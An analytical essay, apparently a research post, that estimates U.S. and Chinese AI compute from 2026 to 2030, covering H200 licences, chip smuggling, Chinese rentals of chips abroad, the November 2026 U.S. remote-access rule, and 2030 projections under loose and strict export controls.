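China's National Development and Reform Commission, the government's main economic planning agency, had to approve each purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. The U.S. allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, according to the article, which draws on Financial Times reporting. Chinese regulators wanted companies to keep most of the chips off the mainland and steered them towards Hong Kong.

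Hong Kong doesn't have the electricity to run 600,000 H200s, so telling a company to install its chips there was, in practice, close to telling it not to buy them. At the 1,472 watts per chip that Epoch AI derived from CoreWeave's disclosures, that many H200s would need almost 900 megawatts, about five times the electrical power for computing in the Horinger buildings that Huawei had running in August.

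Tencent's case is the clearest evidence that Beijing was the main obstacle. Washington approved Tencent's whole request for 150,000 chips, but the company had received only about 10,000 by August. The totals also support this conclusion, since Washington approved about seven times as many chips as Nvidia sold. Nvidia had chips to deliver, as it reportedly held about 500,000 H200s in August, mostly made for Chinese customers.

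Washington caused some of the delay. According to ServerNews, Nvidia said the applications took more than half a year to process and the licences came with strict conditions and volume limits. So for the first few months of 2026, Chinese companies could have received few H200s even if Beijing had welcomed them. From May, U.S. licensing was no longer the tightest limit for the largest buyers, except perhaps Alibaba.

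Sales were low because the Chinese government wanted to reduce the country's dependence on American technology, even as its companies ran short of compute. The companies themselves wanted the chips. They had ordered more than 2 million H200s by January, and they took the small allotments that regulators let through. If Beijing changed its mind, sales could rise quickly, but only up to the American cap.

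### How many chips smugglers brought in

Estimates of how many chips are smuggled into China are uncertain. CNAS estimated 140,000 for 2024, whereas Blablová and Rahman wrote that the number was probably in the tens of thousands. By their figures, China also received about a million Nvidia chips legally that year, most of them cut-down H800s and H20s.

The highest recent estimate, from Nanos and colleagues, is more than 1.5 gigawatts. The number of chips that capacity represents depends on the assumptions.

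| Assumption | Watts per chip | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Hoppers, with their servers | 1,472 | 1.0 million | 1.0 million |
| All Blackwells, with their servers | 2,000 | 750,000 | 1.9 million |
| All H100s, chips alone | 700 | 2.1 million | 2.1 million |

The first row uses CoreWeave's figure, the second uses a round number for recent Blackwell systems, and the third uses the maximum power of the H100 chip alone. The most plausible range is 750,000 to 1 million chips, because the industry usually includes servers when it quotes capacity, and smugglers have handled both Hopper and Blackwell chips. If the 1.5 gigawatts also covered cooling for the buildings, the chip counts would be lower.

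This is a running total of chips that had reached China by late 2026, presumably since the controls began in 2022, so it can't be compared directly with a forecast for one year. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025. Subtracting that leaves about 360,000 for 2026 if the chips were all Hoppers, and well over a million if they were all Blackwells. But Epoch AI's range runs up to 1.6 million, so the subtraction gives very little information about 2026.

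Trade statistics are a better guide to 2026. China records imports by where they were made, while Taiwan records exports by where it sends them. A server that travels from Taiwan to China through Malaysia therefore appears as Taiwanese in China's figures and as a sale to Malaysia in Taiwan's. According to Nanos and colleagues, China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. The same customs category includes ordinary servers that anyone may export to China, so this gap doesn't prove smuggling.

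The price per server is stronger evidence. Servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia had an average value of $350,000 to $450,000, and the average rose sharply in 2026. Ordinary servers cost far less. Nanos and colleagues put the value of the suspicious trade in 2026 at $11 billion or more. If a server costs $400,000 and holds eight AI chips, that amounts to

$$\frac{\$11\text{ billion}}{\$400{,}000}\times 8 = 220{,}000 \text{ chips}$$

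The chips would equal about 58,000 B300s by TPP if they were all Hoppers, or about 132,000 if they were all B200s, each worth about 0.6 of a B300.

Even the lower figure is above the 48,000 that Grunewald allowed for smuggling and proxy production together, though it is well below the Institute for Progress' projection of 276,000. The true number could be higher than the trade data suggest if, as Nanos and colleagues think, re-exports from the United States are the largest source of restricted chips, or lower if ordinary servers make up much of the $11 billion.

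By these estimates, China got more Nvidia compute illegally in 2026 than it did under licence. Beijing's restrictions on H200 purchases evidently didn't stop companies from getting American chips in other ways. But this flow may shrink, because Nvidia has reportedly told its manufacturing partners to halt shipments of AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries.

### Which parts of the forecast held up

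| Source | Forecast, B300-equivalents | Estimated outcome, B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed H200s | 192,000 | 32,000 |
| Huawei chips | 80,000, excluding those made abroad | 230,000, including any made abroad |
| Smuggled chips | up to 48,000, including Huawei chips made abroad | 58,000 to 132,000 |
| Total | 320,000 | 320,000 to 390,000 |

H200s supplied about a tenth of China's new compute instead of the forecast 60%, and Huawei supplied about two-thirds instead of a quarter. These errors largely cancelled out in the total. If only the H200 figure had been wrong, the total would have been about 160,000, barely inside Grunewald's interval.

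The Huawei figure in the outcome column is Epoch AI's estimate for the full year. Epoch breaks the chips down by type and memory, not by how many contain processor dies that TSMC made for Huawei's proxies. Only the older 910Cs are likely to contain many of those dies. Even without the 910Cs, Huawei's output would be about 140,000 B300-equivalents, well above the forecast.

Grunewald was right that memory would limit Huawei's production, but he underestimated how far Huawei would get around that limit by using stockpiled foreign memory and a chip with slower memory. He expected large growth in domestic production only in 2027 and 2028, once CXMT was making more high-bandwidth memory. His figure of 80,000 might still be a reasonable guide to what Huawei could have made with its older designs and no stockpiled or smuggled memory.

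The close match in the totals depends on the unit. If a B300 counts as 2.3 H100s, as it does in FP8, China's new compute in 2026 comes to between 530,000 and 660,000 B300-equivalents, around the top of Grunewald's interval. The change in the mix depends much less on the unit, because the counts for H200s and Huawei's chips, in B300-equivalents, rise by the same factor.

Despite the higher total, the United States kept a very large lead in new compute. Epoch AI puts Nvidia's 2026 output at about 23 million H100-equivalents. If Nvidia makes two-thirds of the world's AI compute, as it seemed to at the end of 2025, the world added about 34 million. China added 1.2 to 1.5 million of that, or about 4%. If U.S. buyers took 75% of the American chips that didn't go to China, the United States added 16 to 20 times as much compute as China that year.

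That ratio falls between the Institute for Progress's two FP8 ratios for 2026, which are about 21 with no exports or smuggling and about 10 with smuggling alone. Huawei made more than the institute had assumed, but so did Nvidia. If China had taken all 879,000 licensed chips, most of which Nvidia had already built, China's new compute would have been at least 50% larger, and the ratio would have fallen to between 11 and 13.

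## Counting chips rented abroad at the end of 2026

Besides the American chips they buy or smuggle, Chinese companies rent others, largely in Southeast Asian data centres. The counts by owner that give China about 5% of the world's AI compute exclude these rented chips. In December 2026, Konstantin Pilz and Saif Khan estimated in *How to Increase America's AI Lead Over China* that Chinese companies rent 670,000 B300-equivalents, a third of all the compute they can use.

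Pilz was the lead author of the 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers, and Khan was the lead author of the Institute for Progress' study of H200 sales. As their title suggests, they want the American lead to grow. A large figure for rentals strengthens the case for restricting them, so the estimate is worth checking against others.

### From chip shipments to a national ratio

Pilz and Khan combine data on chip shipments with estimates of Chinese access to chips and of data centre growth in each region. Shipments can show how much compute exists, but a chip that Nvidia delivers to a server maker in Taiwan might end up in Texas or Malaysia. Data centre growth suggests which regions have the buildings and power for new chips. Neither helps much in working out who rents a chip or how many chips smugglers have moved, so Pilz and Khan need a separate estimate of Chinese access.

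The resulting ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute is about 11 if chips are counted by location and 8.1 if they are counted by user. If the 670,000 B300-equivalents rented abroad are a third of what Chinese companies can use, the total is about 2 million, of which about 1.34 million are in China. Multiplying the 1.34 million by 11 and the 2 million by 8.1 gives the American totals by location and by user.

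| Basis | United States, millions | China, millions | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By location | 14.7 | 1.34 | 11 |
| U.S. by location, China by user | 14.7 | 2.01 | 7.3 |
| By user | 16.3 | 2.01 | 8.1 |

Counting only Chinese rentals abroad lowers the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute from 11 to 7.3. Counting American companies' use of data centres abroad as well raises it to 8.1, because those companies use about 1.6 million B300-equivalents more than the United States hosts. The middle row counts Chinese compute by user but American compute by location, a mix that Rhodium Group's projections also use. This makes the American lead look smaller than it is when both countries are counted the same way, whether by user or by location.

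Pilz and Khan's location ratio of 11 fits the earlier evidence fairly well. China had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling, and added 1.2 to 1.5 million in 2026. The world had about 21 million and added about 34 million. If 72% of the world total is in the United States, as in Epoch AI's count by destination, the ratio is 12 to 13. Pilz and Khan's figure is a little lower, perhaps because many of the newest American chips aren't running yet.

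The same sum gives China 3.0 to 3.3 million H100-equivalents, or 1.3 to 1.4 million B300-equivalents at 2.3 H100s per B300, which agrees with the 1.34 million in the table. Converting by total processing performance (TPP) instead would give under a million B300-equivalents, so the agreement depends on which conversion is used.

Epoch AI's count by destination leaves 18% of AI compute for the rest of the world. If the rest of the world also uses 18%, the United States uses 73% and China uses 9%. Rented chips account for three of China's nine percentage points.

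### The largest developers

National totals include chips that run advertising systems, ordinary cloud services and small companies' models, so Pilz and Khan also compare the five largest AI developers on each side. The five U.S. developers have about 10 times as much compute as the five Chinese ones, with an 80% interval of 6 to 18. The national ratio of 8.1 is well inside that interval, so there's little evidence that the gap between leading developers is wider than the gap between countries.

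| Developer | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | about 1.8 million |
| Anthropic | about 1.8 million |
| Seed, ByteDance's AI research division | 350,000 |
| DeepSeek | 35,000 |

OpenAI and Anthropic each have nearly as much compute as all Chinese companies combined, and about five times as much as Seed. The gap within China is even larger, since Seed has ten times as much as DeepSeek. OpenAI has about 51 times as much as DeepSeek, but that ratio reflects DeepSeek's small size as much as China's shortage of chips.

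The OpenAI figure is plausible. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI was using 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025. At 2.3 H100s per B300, 1.8 million B300-equivalents is about 4.1 million H100-equivalents, so OpenAI's compute would have grown 2.4-fold in a year, roughly in line with the world total. DeepSeek's position could change faster. At the same conversion, its planned cluster of 160,000 Ascend 950DTs would add about 35,000 B300-equivalents and double its compute, unless Pilz and Khan's figure already includes part of the cluster.

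The top five U.S. developers' lead over their Chinese counterparts falls from 10 times to 6.2 times when compute is measured by memory bandwidth instead of arithmetic speed, because the Chinese developers' chips have about 1.6 times as much bandwidth per unit of speed. Huawei's 910C, for example, has 76% of an H100's rated speed but about 96% of its bandwidth. The difference is larger for the H20, which has more bandwidth than an H100. China bought nearly 1.5 million H20s, which count as only about 224,000 H100-equivalents by arithmetic speed.

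The bandwidth ratio is probably the better guide to how many users each side can serve, and the ratio of 10 is probably the better guide to how much training each can do.

### What Chinese companies rent

The reported deals range from a few thousand chips to very large campuses. The Carnegie Endowment, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre to train systems for finance and science. It also reports that Tencent agreed in December 2025 to rent 15,000 B200s from a Japanese cloud company for $1.2 billion. According to The Decoder, ByteDance has rented H100 servers in Malaysia since February 2025 from Aolani Cloud, which has Singaporean investors and a holding company in the Cayman Islands.

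By TPP, Tencent's 15,000 B200s are equivalent to about 9,000 B300s. Reaching Pilz and Khan's 670,000 would take about 75 deals of that size. Either a few much larger clusters provide most of the rented compute, or journalists have missed many rentals.

These arrangements were legal. Washington barred sales of Blackwells to Chinese customers, but it didn't limit how many they could rent. Nvidia told the Wall Street Journal that the export rules "by design" let companies build and run clouds outside controlled countries. Aolani said that its customers don't own the chips or have any claim to them.

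Chinese companies seem able to do large-scale training on chips rented abroad, despite the delay in sending data between China and foreign data centres. The chips in a training run exchange data constantly with each other, but they can all be in one building, and it matters little if an engineer's commands take a fraction of a second longer to arrive. According to the Carnegie Endowment, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models in Southeast Asia. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from a newsletter about China and technology, suggests instead that the delay probably prevents large-scale training. A reader of that article pointed out that rules against sending Chinese users' data abroad may be a more serious obstacle.

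### Earlier estimates

Pilz and Khan weren't the first to estimate the rentals. King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, set an upper and a lower bound. For the upper bound, she started with about 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to the end of 2025 and removed what Chinese companies could not be renting:

1. Taking out sales to China and to companies that don't offer cloud services left about 16 million.
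2. Taking out the compute that American frontier labs use left about 11 million.
3. Sorting through Nvidia's unidentified customers brought the total down to about 9 million.

This is the amount available to rent, and Chinese companies compete for it with every other cloud customer in the world. It would be very surprising if they rented most of it.

King's lower bound is 670,000 H100-equivalents, the sum of the rentals that journalists and companies have reported. Pilz and Khan's figure is also 670,000, but it is in B300-equivalents and so represents between two and four times as much compute. King thinks the true figure is probably close to her lower bound if the reports are accurate. I expect it was higher, because accurate reports can still be incomplete and a company that rents restricted chips has little reason to advertise it.

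ChinaTalk tried to allow for the missing deals. It assigned a range to each known cluster. The largest source of uncertainty was a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in the Malaysian state of Johor. ChinaTalk then added ranges for rentals in American, European and other Asian data centres, based on tender documents and news reports, and multiplied the result to account for undiscovered access. A Monte Carlo simulation gave a median of about 1.03 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

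The table converts each estimate using a range of 2.3 to 3.8 H100s per B300. The low end is the FP8 ratio, and the high end is the Institute for Progress' ratio by TPP.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| King, lower bound | 670,000 | 180,000 to 290,000 |
| ChinaTalk, median | 1.03 million | 270,000 to 450,000 |
| Pilz and Khan | 1.5 to 2.5 million | 670,000 |
| King, upper bound | 9 million | 2.4 to 3.9 million |

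Growth could explain much of the difference between ChinaTalk's estimate and Pilz and Khan's. ChinaTalk published its estimate by May 2026, and the world's stock of AI compute more than doubled that year. If Chinese rentals also doubled between the spring and December, ChinaTalk's median would reach about 2.1 million H100-equivalents, in the middle of the converted range for Pilz and Khan.

Rentals also make up a similar share of Chinese companies' compute in both estimates, at 36% of 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's count and a third in Pilz and Khan's. King says the rentals in ChinaTalk's count would increase China's compute by at least 80%, but she gets that figure by starting from a smaller domestic total. With ChinaTalk's own domestic total of about 1.8 million, the increase is 57%.

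Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, estimated how much compute China would need to train and serve its models and arrived at about 2.8 million as well. He worked independently but admits to a good deal of guesswork. His estimate tests only the total, so the two articles would still agree if ChinaTalk had counted half a million too many rented chips and half a million too few smuggled ones.

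### Why the range is so wide

Cloud companies report their revenue, as Nvidia does, but they don't have to say which customers it came from or how many chips each one used. ChinaTalk asked the four major American cloud providers what share of their compute served Chinese firms, and none would say. Smaller providers are even harder to track. ChinaTalk had heard many stories of Chinese customers asking them for compute, but couldn't tell how many of those providers agreed.

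The government may not know either. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed "know your customer" rules requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign users, but no such general requirement was in force when ChinaTalk and King made their estimates. As far as King knows, providers don't voluntarily share the figures with the government.

The January 2026 regulation on H200s requires exporters applying for licences to list any intended remote users in China or with a Chinese parent company, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*. This covers only chips that exporters ship under that policy, so it wouldn't cover a Blackwell that a Malaysian company already had. The lists also go to the government rather than the public.

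ChinaTalk's multiplier for undiscovered rentals is therefore a judgement about how much journalists have missed, much like Epoch AI's 25% detection rate for smuggling. Customer records could narrow the multiplier's range, which more simulations can't do. A legal duty to report large Chinese customers would probably improve these estimates more than any change in method.

### The November 2026 rule

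In 2009, the U.S. Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity over the internet wasn't subject to its export regulations, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could therefore rent a Chinese company chips that nobody could legally ship to China.

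The interim final rule of 19 November 2026 narrows this gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions, and that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written it. Interim final rules take effect immediately, and BIS is collecting comments on this one until 19 January 2027.

The rule controls the chips rather than the rental service. A company needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows they will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to firms whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a U.S. arms embargo. A little over 200 B300s would reach that threshold. INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwells would be about seven times the threshold if they are B200s, and Tencent's 15,000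 B200s would be about 45 times.

Several provisions, which Morrison Foerster sets out, make the threshold hard to avoid:

- An operator can't stay under it by dividing chips among several sites if a network joins the sites so that they share work as a single system.
- The rule covers changes of use. If an operator imports chips for a Japanese customer and later rents them to a Chinese one, it may need a licence then.
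- Putting American chips into a foreign-made server doesn't exempt them, however small a part of the server's value they are.
- Data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese firms have 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

Under the first provision, Chinese companies would need to spread their rentals across more than 3,000 unconnected data centres, each below the threshold, to keep renting 670,000 B300-equivalents. The 90 days run until 17 February 2027, which is one reason an estimate for the end of 2026 can still include so many rented chips even though the rule had already taken effect.

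A second part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to or within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the grounds that chips might be diverted from there. Companies with American headquarters or parents can qualify for an exclusion, but the exporter has to report the transaction. Oracle might therefore still be able to import chips for its own use in Johor without a licence, but it would need one to use them to provide large amounts of compute to ByteDance.

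The rule still leaves Chinese companies some ways to use chips abroad. It contains an exception related to commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products a person sees. Depending on its scope, this could matter a lot to ByteDance, because TikTok, its best-known product, relies on recommendations. The licence requirement also depends on what the exporter or operator knows, so it might not apply if a provider rents to a reseller without realising that a Chinese company is running the work. Chips that stay in the United States are not exported, and Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres there and use them from abroad.

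### The first weeks under the rule

By 4 December, two weeks after the rule took effect, the clearest response had come from suppliers and lenders. Nvidia had reportedly halted server shipments to four Southeast Asian countries. Dell and Supermicro had told customers there that they couldn't deliver servers already on order, according to reports that Nanos and colleagues collected. Data centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

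These reports are second-hand and mostly concern future capacity. A cancelled delivery prevents a rental from starting, and a frozen loan may stop a building from opening, but neither stops Chinese companies from using the chips they were already using. The attempted sales are a stronger sign, because an operator that expected a licence would have less reason to sell.

Selling may be difficult because the new requirement also covers transfers within the five named countries. An operator in Malaysia that wants to avoid applying for a licence would have to look mainly for American buyers. Chinese tenants have reserved much of the region's capacity in contracts of five to seven years, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An operator that ends such a contract loses years of expected income and may face a legal dispute. Some operators will probably wait until February to see how strictly the government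 applies the rule.

### The ratio if the rentals ended

If every Chinese rental abroad ended, Chinese companies would lose a third of their compute. With the American total unchanged, the ratio by user would rise by half:

$$\frac{8.1}{1-\tfrac{1}{3}} \approx 12$$

If American companies took over all the chips, their total would rise from 16.3 million to 17.0 million B300-equivalents, and the U.S.-to-China ratio would be 12.7. The ratio would be about the same whoever got the chips afterwards, as long as they didn't go to China.

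China would lose 670,000 rented B300-equivalents. Measured by TPP, that is about twice what it acquired in all of 2026, and measured by FP8, it is at least as much as it acquired. World shares would change less. Under the earlier assumption about the rest of the world, China's share would fall from 9% to 6%, and the U.S. share would rise from 73% to at most 76%.

For the ratio to reach 12, the government would have to close or police the remaining routes by refusing most licences, interpreting the recommender exception narrowly and dealing with rentals inside the United States. If only half of the rentals ended, the ratio would be 9.7.

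The chips would also have to stay out of China. Operators in a hurry to sell might sell to smugglers, who already have routes through Malaysia and Indonesia. If half of the rented chips ended up in China this way, the ratio would again be 9.7. The United States would also be even less likely to find out who was using them, and the provider could no longer switch them off, as it can while they are rented out and stay in its building.

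Finally, Chinese companies would have to fail to replace the compute they lost. The quickest replacement is the stock of about 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong, which Beijing has kept off the mainland. By TPP, they equal about 160,000 B300s. If Pilz and Khan's Chinese total doesn't already include them, letting them in would bring the ratio back down to about 11. Beijing kept them out while its companies could still rent Blackwells abroad, and it may let them in once those companies can't.

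The rule could also have a large effect well before the ratio gets near 12. World compute is growing so fast that a freeze on new rentals would reduce their share of Chinese access even if every existing contract continued. If rentals stayed at 670,000 while all other compute on both sides doubled, they would fall from a third of Chinese access to a fifth, and the ratio would rise from 8.1 to about 9.7. Rhodium Group's projections to 2030 depend heavily on whether Washington can sustain such a freeze.

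## Projections to 2030 under loose and strict controls

About two weeks after the rule on remote access took effect, Rhodium Group published projections of U.S. and Chinese compute to 2030. In that year, the United States would have between 3 and 17 times as much compute as China, depending on U.S. policy and how many chips China can make.

### Rhodium's four results

The projections compare two policies. Under a transactional policy, Chinese companies keep renting American chips, but through large U.S. cloud companies. Under strict enforcement, Washington clamps down on remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each policy has two projections, one in which Chinese chip production stays weak and one in which it scales up well. The table gives the ratio between U.S. and Chinese compute in 2030, with China's compute as a percentage of the U.S. total in brackets.

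| Policy | Weak Chinese production | Strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 5 (20%) | 3 (33%) |
| Strict enforcement | 17 (6%) | 5 (20%) |

In 2027, the ratio is 7 under the transactional policy and 12 under strict enforcement. Rhodium Group describes the 12 as double a gap of 6, which is probably the level before enforcement begins, since even the transactional policy gives 7 in 2027. The 6 is a little below the 7.3 that Pilz and Khan's figures give for the end of 2026 on the same basis.

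Compared with the transactional policy, strict enforcement raises the 2030 ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute by a factor of 3.4 if Chinese production stays weak and 1.7 if it succeeds. The amount of compute at stake is similar in both cases. The transactional policy gives China extra compute equal to 14% of the U.S. total if production stays weak and 13% if it succeeds. The factor is smaller when production succeeds because China would already have more compute under strict enforcement.

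A simple sum reproduces all four results:

$$r \approx \frac{1}{0.06 + 0.14\,L + 0.14\,P}$$

*L* is 1 under the transactional policy and 0 under strict enforcement, while *P* is 1 if Chinese chip production is strong and 0 if it is weak. When both are 1, the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute is 2.9, which rounds to 3. The transactional policy and strong production each add about the same amount of Chinese compute, so the ratio is 5 under the transactional policy with weak production and also under strict enforcement with strong production.

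### How many chips the results require

If U.S. compute doubled every year, China's would have to grow at the following rates to match the ratios for 2027 and 2030.

| Policy and Chinese production | Ratio in 2027 | Ratio in 2030 | Chinese growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional, weak | 7 | 5 | 2.2-fold |
| Transactional, strong | 7 | 3 | 2.7-fold |
| Strict, weak | 12 | 17 | 1.8-fold |
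| Strict, strong | 12 | 5 | 2.7-fold |

To see whether China could produce enough chips for this, one needs an estimate of the U.S. total in 2030. A rough one can start from figures for 2026:

1. Pilz and Khan's estimate for the end of 2026 comes to about 34 million H100-equivalents located in the United States.
2. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's output to rise from 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to nearly 100 million in 2028. With 50 million in 2027 and no growth after 2028, Nvidia would make about 350 million in four years.
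3. If Nvidia still makes two-thirds of the world's AI compute and 72% of the total goes to the United States, the country adds about 380 million.

That gives roughly 410 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2030, so U.S. compute would grow a little less than twofold each year. Past growth has been much faster. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) reports that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, though *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that growth has slowed since a surge in 2023.

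If the U.S. total is 410 million, China would have 24 million at a U.S.-to-China ratio of 17 and 82 million at a ratio of 5. Under strict enforcement, Chinese factories would have to produce nearly all of China's total, because China has only about 3 million today.

Epoch AI projects that CXMT will expand from 30,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. Even so, Huawei would make only about 1 million H100-equivalents with Chinese memory in 2028. Output could grow much faster after that. Analysts expect CXMT to triple its total capacity by 2030, and the share going to HBM could rise from 9% to over 30%. Together, these changes would mean about ten times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026.

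In an optimistic case, China's HBM capacity grows 18-fold and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. Scaling this down to tenfold growth gives 7 to 10 million. The next table also includes output from other Chinese chip designers, production from earlier years, and the chips China already has.

| Path to the end of 2030 | Chinese total, millions of H100-equivalents | Compute ratio |
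|---|---|---|
| HBM capacity grows tenfold | 21 | 20 |
| Rhodium Group: strict policy, weak production | 24 | 17 |
| HBM capacity grows 18-fold | 33 | 12 |
| Rhodium Group: strict policy, strong production | 82 | 5 |

By this estimate, the weak path is close to what memory industry analysts already expect. The strong path requires about two and a half times as much compute as Epoch AI projects in its optimistic case.

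However, the U.S. total is uncertain and may be too high for this comparison. The same method gives a ratio of over 20 in 2027, compared with 12 in the projections. Rhodium Group may expect slower American growth, more Chinese production, or enforcement that takes most of the year to work. But even if the U.S. total were half as large, China would need 41 million H100-equivalents to bring the ratio to 5, which is more than it has in the optimistic case.

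More memory would help Huawei less as time goes on. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei could get from Chinese suppliers. Epoch AI expects this gap to shrink to 11-fold by 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage in processing speed per gigabyte of memory grows from 2.7-fold to 9-fold, because its chips' speed increases much faster than that of Huawei's. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it could buy at home, at a cost of over $40 billion, it would produce only about 11% as much compute as Nvidia.

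Huawei's projected 2028 output using Chinese HBM is 3.2% of Nvidia's by memory bandwidth, compared with 1% by processing speed. Memory bandwidth is the better guide to how many users China could serve.

The strong column is best read as an upper limit on Chinese success. Forecasters underestimated Huawei's output in 2026 too, but the stockpile of foreign memory that helped the company that year will be gone.

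### Rented chips on both sides of the ratio

The projections measure U.S. compute by where it is located but Chinese compute by who uses it. This difference matters most under the transactional policy, because that policy sends Chinese customers to American cloud companies, which have many of their data centres in the United States.

Suppose the United States hosts 100 units of compute in 2030 and Chinese firms can use 20, of which they rent 14 in American data centres. The published measure gives a U.S.-to-Chinese ratio of 5, but it counts the 14 rented units on both sides. Counting by user gives 86 ÷ 20, or 4.3. Counting by location gives 100 ÷ 6, or about 17, the same as under strict enforcement with weak Chinese production. If Chinese firms bought H200s and installed them in China instead of renting some of the 14 units, the ratio by location would be lower.

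The two scenarios with a ratio of 5 also differ in who controls China's compute. Under the transactional policy with weak production, American companies could control most of it, and the U.S. government could order them to cut it off. The ratio would then rise from 5 to as much as 17. Under strict enforcement with strong production, the compute consists mostly of chips that China made and owns, so the U.S. government could not cut it off.

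This difference is the best argument for the transactional policy. According to Rhodium Group, the policy's supporters are betting that China's dependence will give the United States leverage. That will work only if Washington is willing to cut off access and China hasn't prepared for a cutoff by building its own industry.

### Whether strict controls would raise Chinese production

If Jensen Huang and other critics of export controls are right, strict enforcement would push China from weak to strong production. The fair comparison would then be between loose controls with weak Chinese production and strict controls with strong Chinese production, and the table gives a ratio of 5 for both.

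The projections don't seem to include an effect of U.S. export policy on Chinese production. Strong production adds compute equal to about 14% of the U.S. total under strict enforcement and 13% under the transactional policy, so production looks the same under both policies. This inference is uncertain because the ratios are rounded. A ratio given as 3 could be anywhere from 2.5 to 3.5, which leaves room for a moderate effect in either direction.

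By the sum above, strict enforcement leaves China with less compute in 2030 than the transactional policy with weak production does, unless enforcement causes the whole difference between weak and strong production. If it caused half of the difference, *P* would be 0.5 and the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute would be about 7.7, still higher than the 5 under the transactional policy with weak production.

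Uncertainty about China's production doesn't change this result much. If China had a 50% chance of strong production under strict enforcement and only a 20% chance under the transactional policy, it would on average have 13% as much compute as the United States under the first policy and 23% under the second.

The main evidence that controls speed up Chinese production is the size of China's market. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* argues that this protected home market lets Chinese companies cut costs, pay for research and justify larger factories. Controls protect the market further by keeping American chips out. But Beijing kept about 600,000 licensed H200s off the mainland in 2026, so withdrawing the licences would add little protection. Cutting off rentals might matter more, because Chinese companies that now rent Blackwells in Malaysia would have to look for chips at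 home.

Epoch AI, by contrast, finds that controls limit both the number of chips Huawei can make and the speed of each one. *Why America Wins*, an AI Futures Project essay defending the forecasts in the group's scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates that China may be able to make significant numbers of its own chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre. The group estimates that robust enforcement that also covered key equipment and components could delay China's independence in chipmaking until the late 2030s.

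These views are more compatible than they seem, because bans on selling chips raise demand for Huawei's products, while bans on selling chipmaking equipment limit its output. Rhodium Group's strict scenario mostly covers chips and remote access. If Washington enforced those controls but left gaps in the equipment rules, China would have a stronger reason to make more chips and could still get the equipment to do it.

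The critics' case is also stronger for the years after 2030. An issue brief by ICLE, a law and economics think tank, reports the argument that China will probably develop its own chip industry if major advances in AI take ten years or more. Controls would then have cost American companies revenue and pushed China towards self-sufficiency. A projection to 2030 leaves out most of the period in which China could develop that industry, but it includes the early years, when strict enforcement widens the U.S. lead most.

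### Europe 2031 and the AI Futures Project

Europe 2031 forecasts a single path instead of comparing policies. It expects global AI compute to grow from about 30 gigawatts at the start of 2026 to about 370 in 2031. Annual growth slows from 2.2-fold today to 1.25-fold, mainly because of a shortage of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines. To check the forecast, it estimates that about 700 of these machines will be in use by 2031. If half of their capacity went to AI chips, they could make enough chips for 390 to 430 gigawatts between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast requires.

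China's share rises from about 11% to 15% by 2031, while Europe has around 5% and the rest of the world 11%. That leaves the United States with just under 70%, a compute ratio of about

$$\frac{69}{15} \approx 4.6$$

This forecast looks like Rhodium Group's scenario of transactional policy with weak production, but it measures electrical power. Chinese-owned chips do about 40% as many operations per watt as other chips. If that stayed true until 2031, the United States would have about 11.5 times China's capacity in operations per second, and China's share of the world's computing capacity would be 6.6%, up from about 5% today.

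Chinese chips could also fall further behind in efficiency. Nvidia says its Rubin generation delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of Blackwell, according to Epoch AI, and SMIC will not match TSMC's processes this decade. If Chinese chips did only a quarter as many operations per watt as other chips, China's share of computing capacity would be about 4%. China's share of the world's AI power consumption could then rise by four percentage points while its share of compute fell.

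Europe 2031 calculates the American share by subtracting everyone else's, so the figure is less direct than the Chinese one. The 11% for the rest of the world comes to about 41 gigawatts, but the large projects listed to support it add up to just under 24. If the remaining capacity were never built and the chips went to the United States instead, the American share would rise to about 73%. The forecast also counts European compute by data centre location, but takes China's current share from a count by owner. American companies' data centres in France or Norway therefore lower the U.S. share, even though the companies still control them.

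European policy could change Europe's share of global AI compute a lot with little effect on the balance between the United States and China. In one scenario, Europe reaches 15% of the world total, mostly at the expense of the United States, whose share falls nine percentage points to around 60%. China loses about 1.5 points, and the ratio of U.S. to Chinese compute only falls from 4.6 to 4.4.

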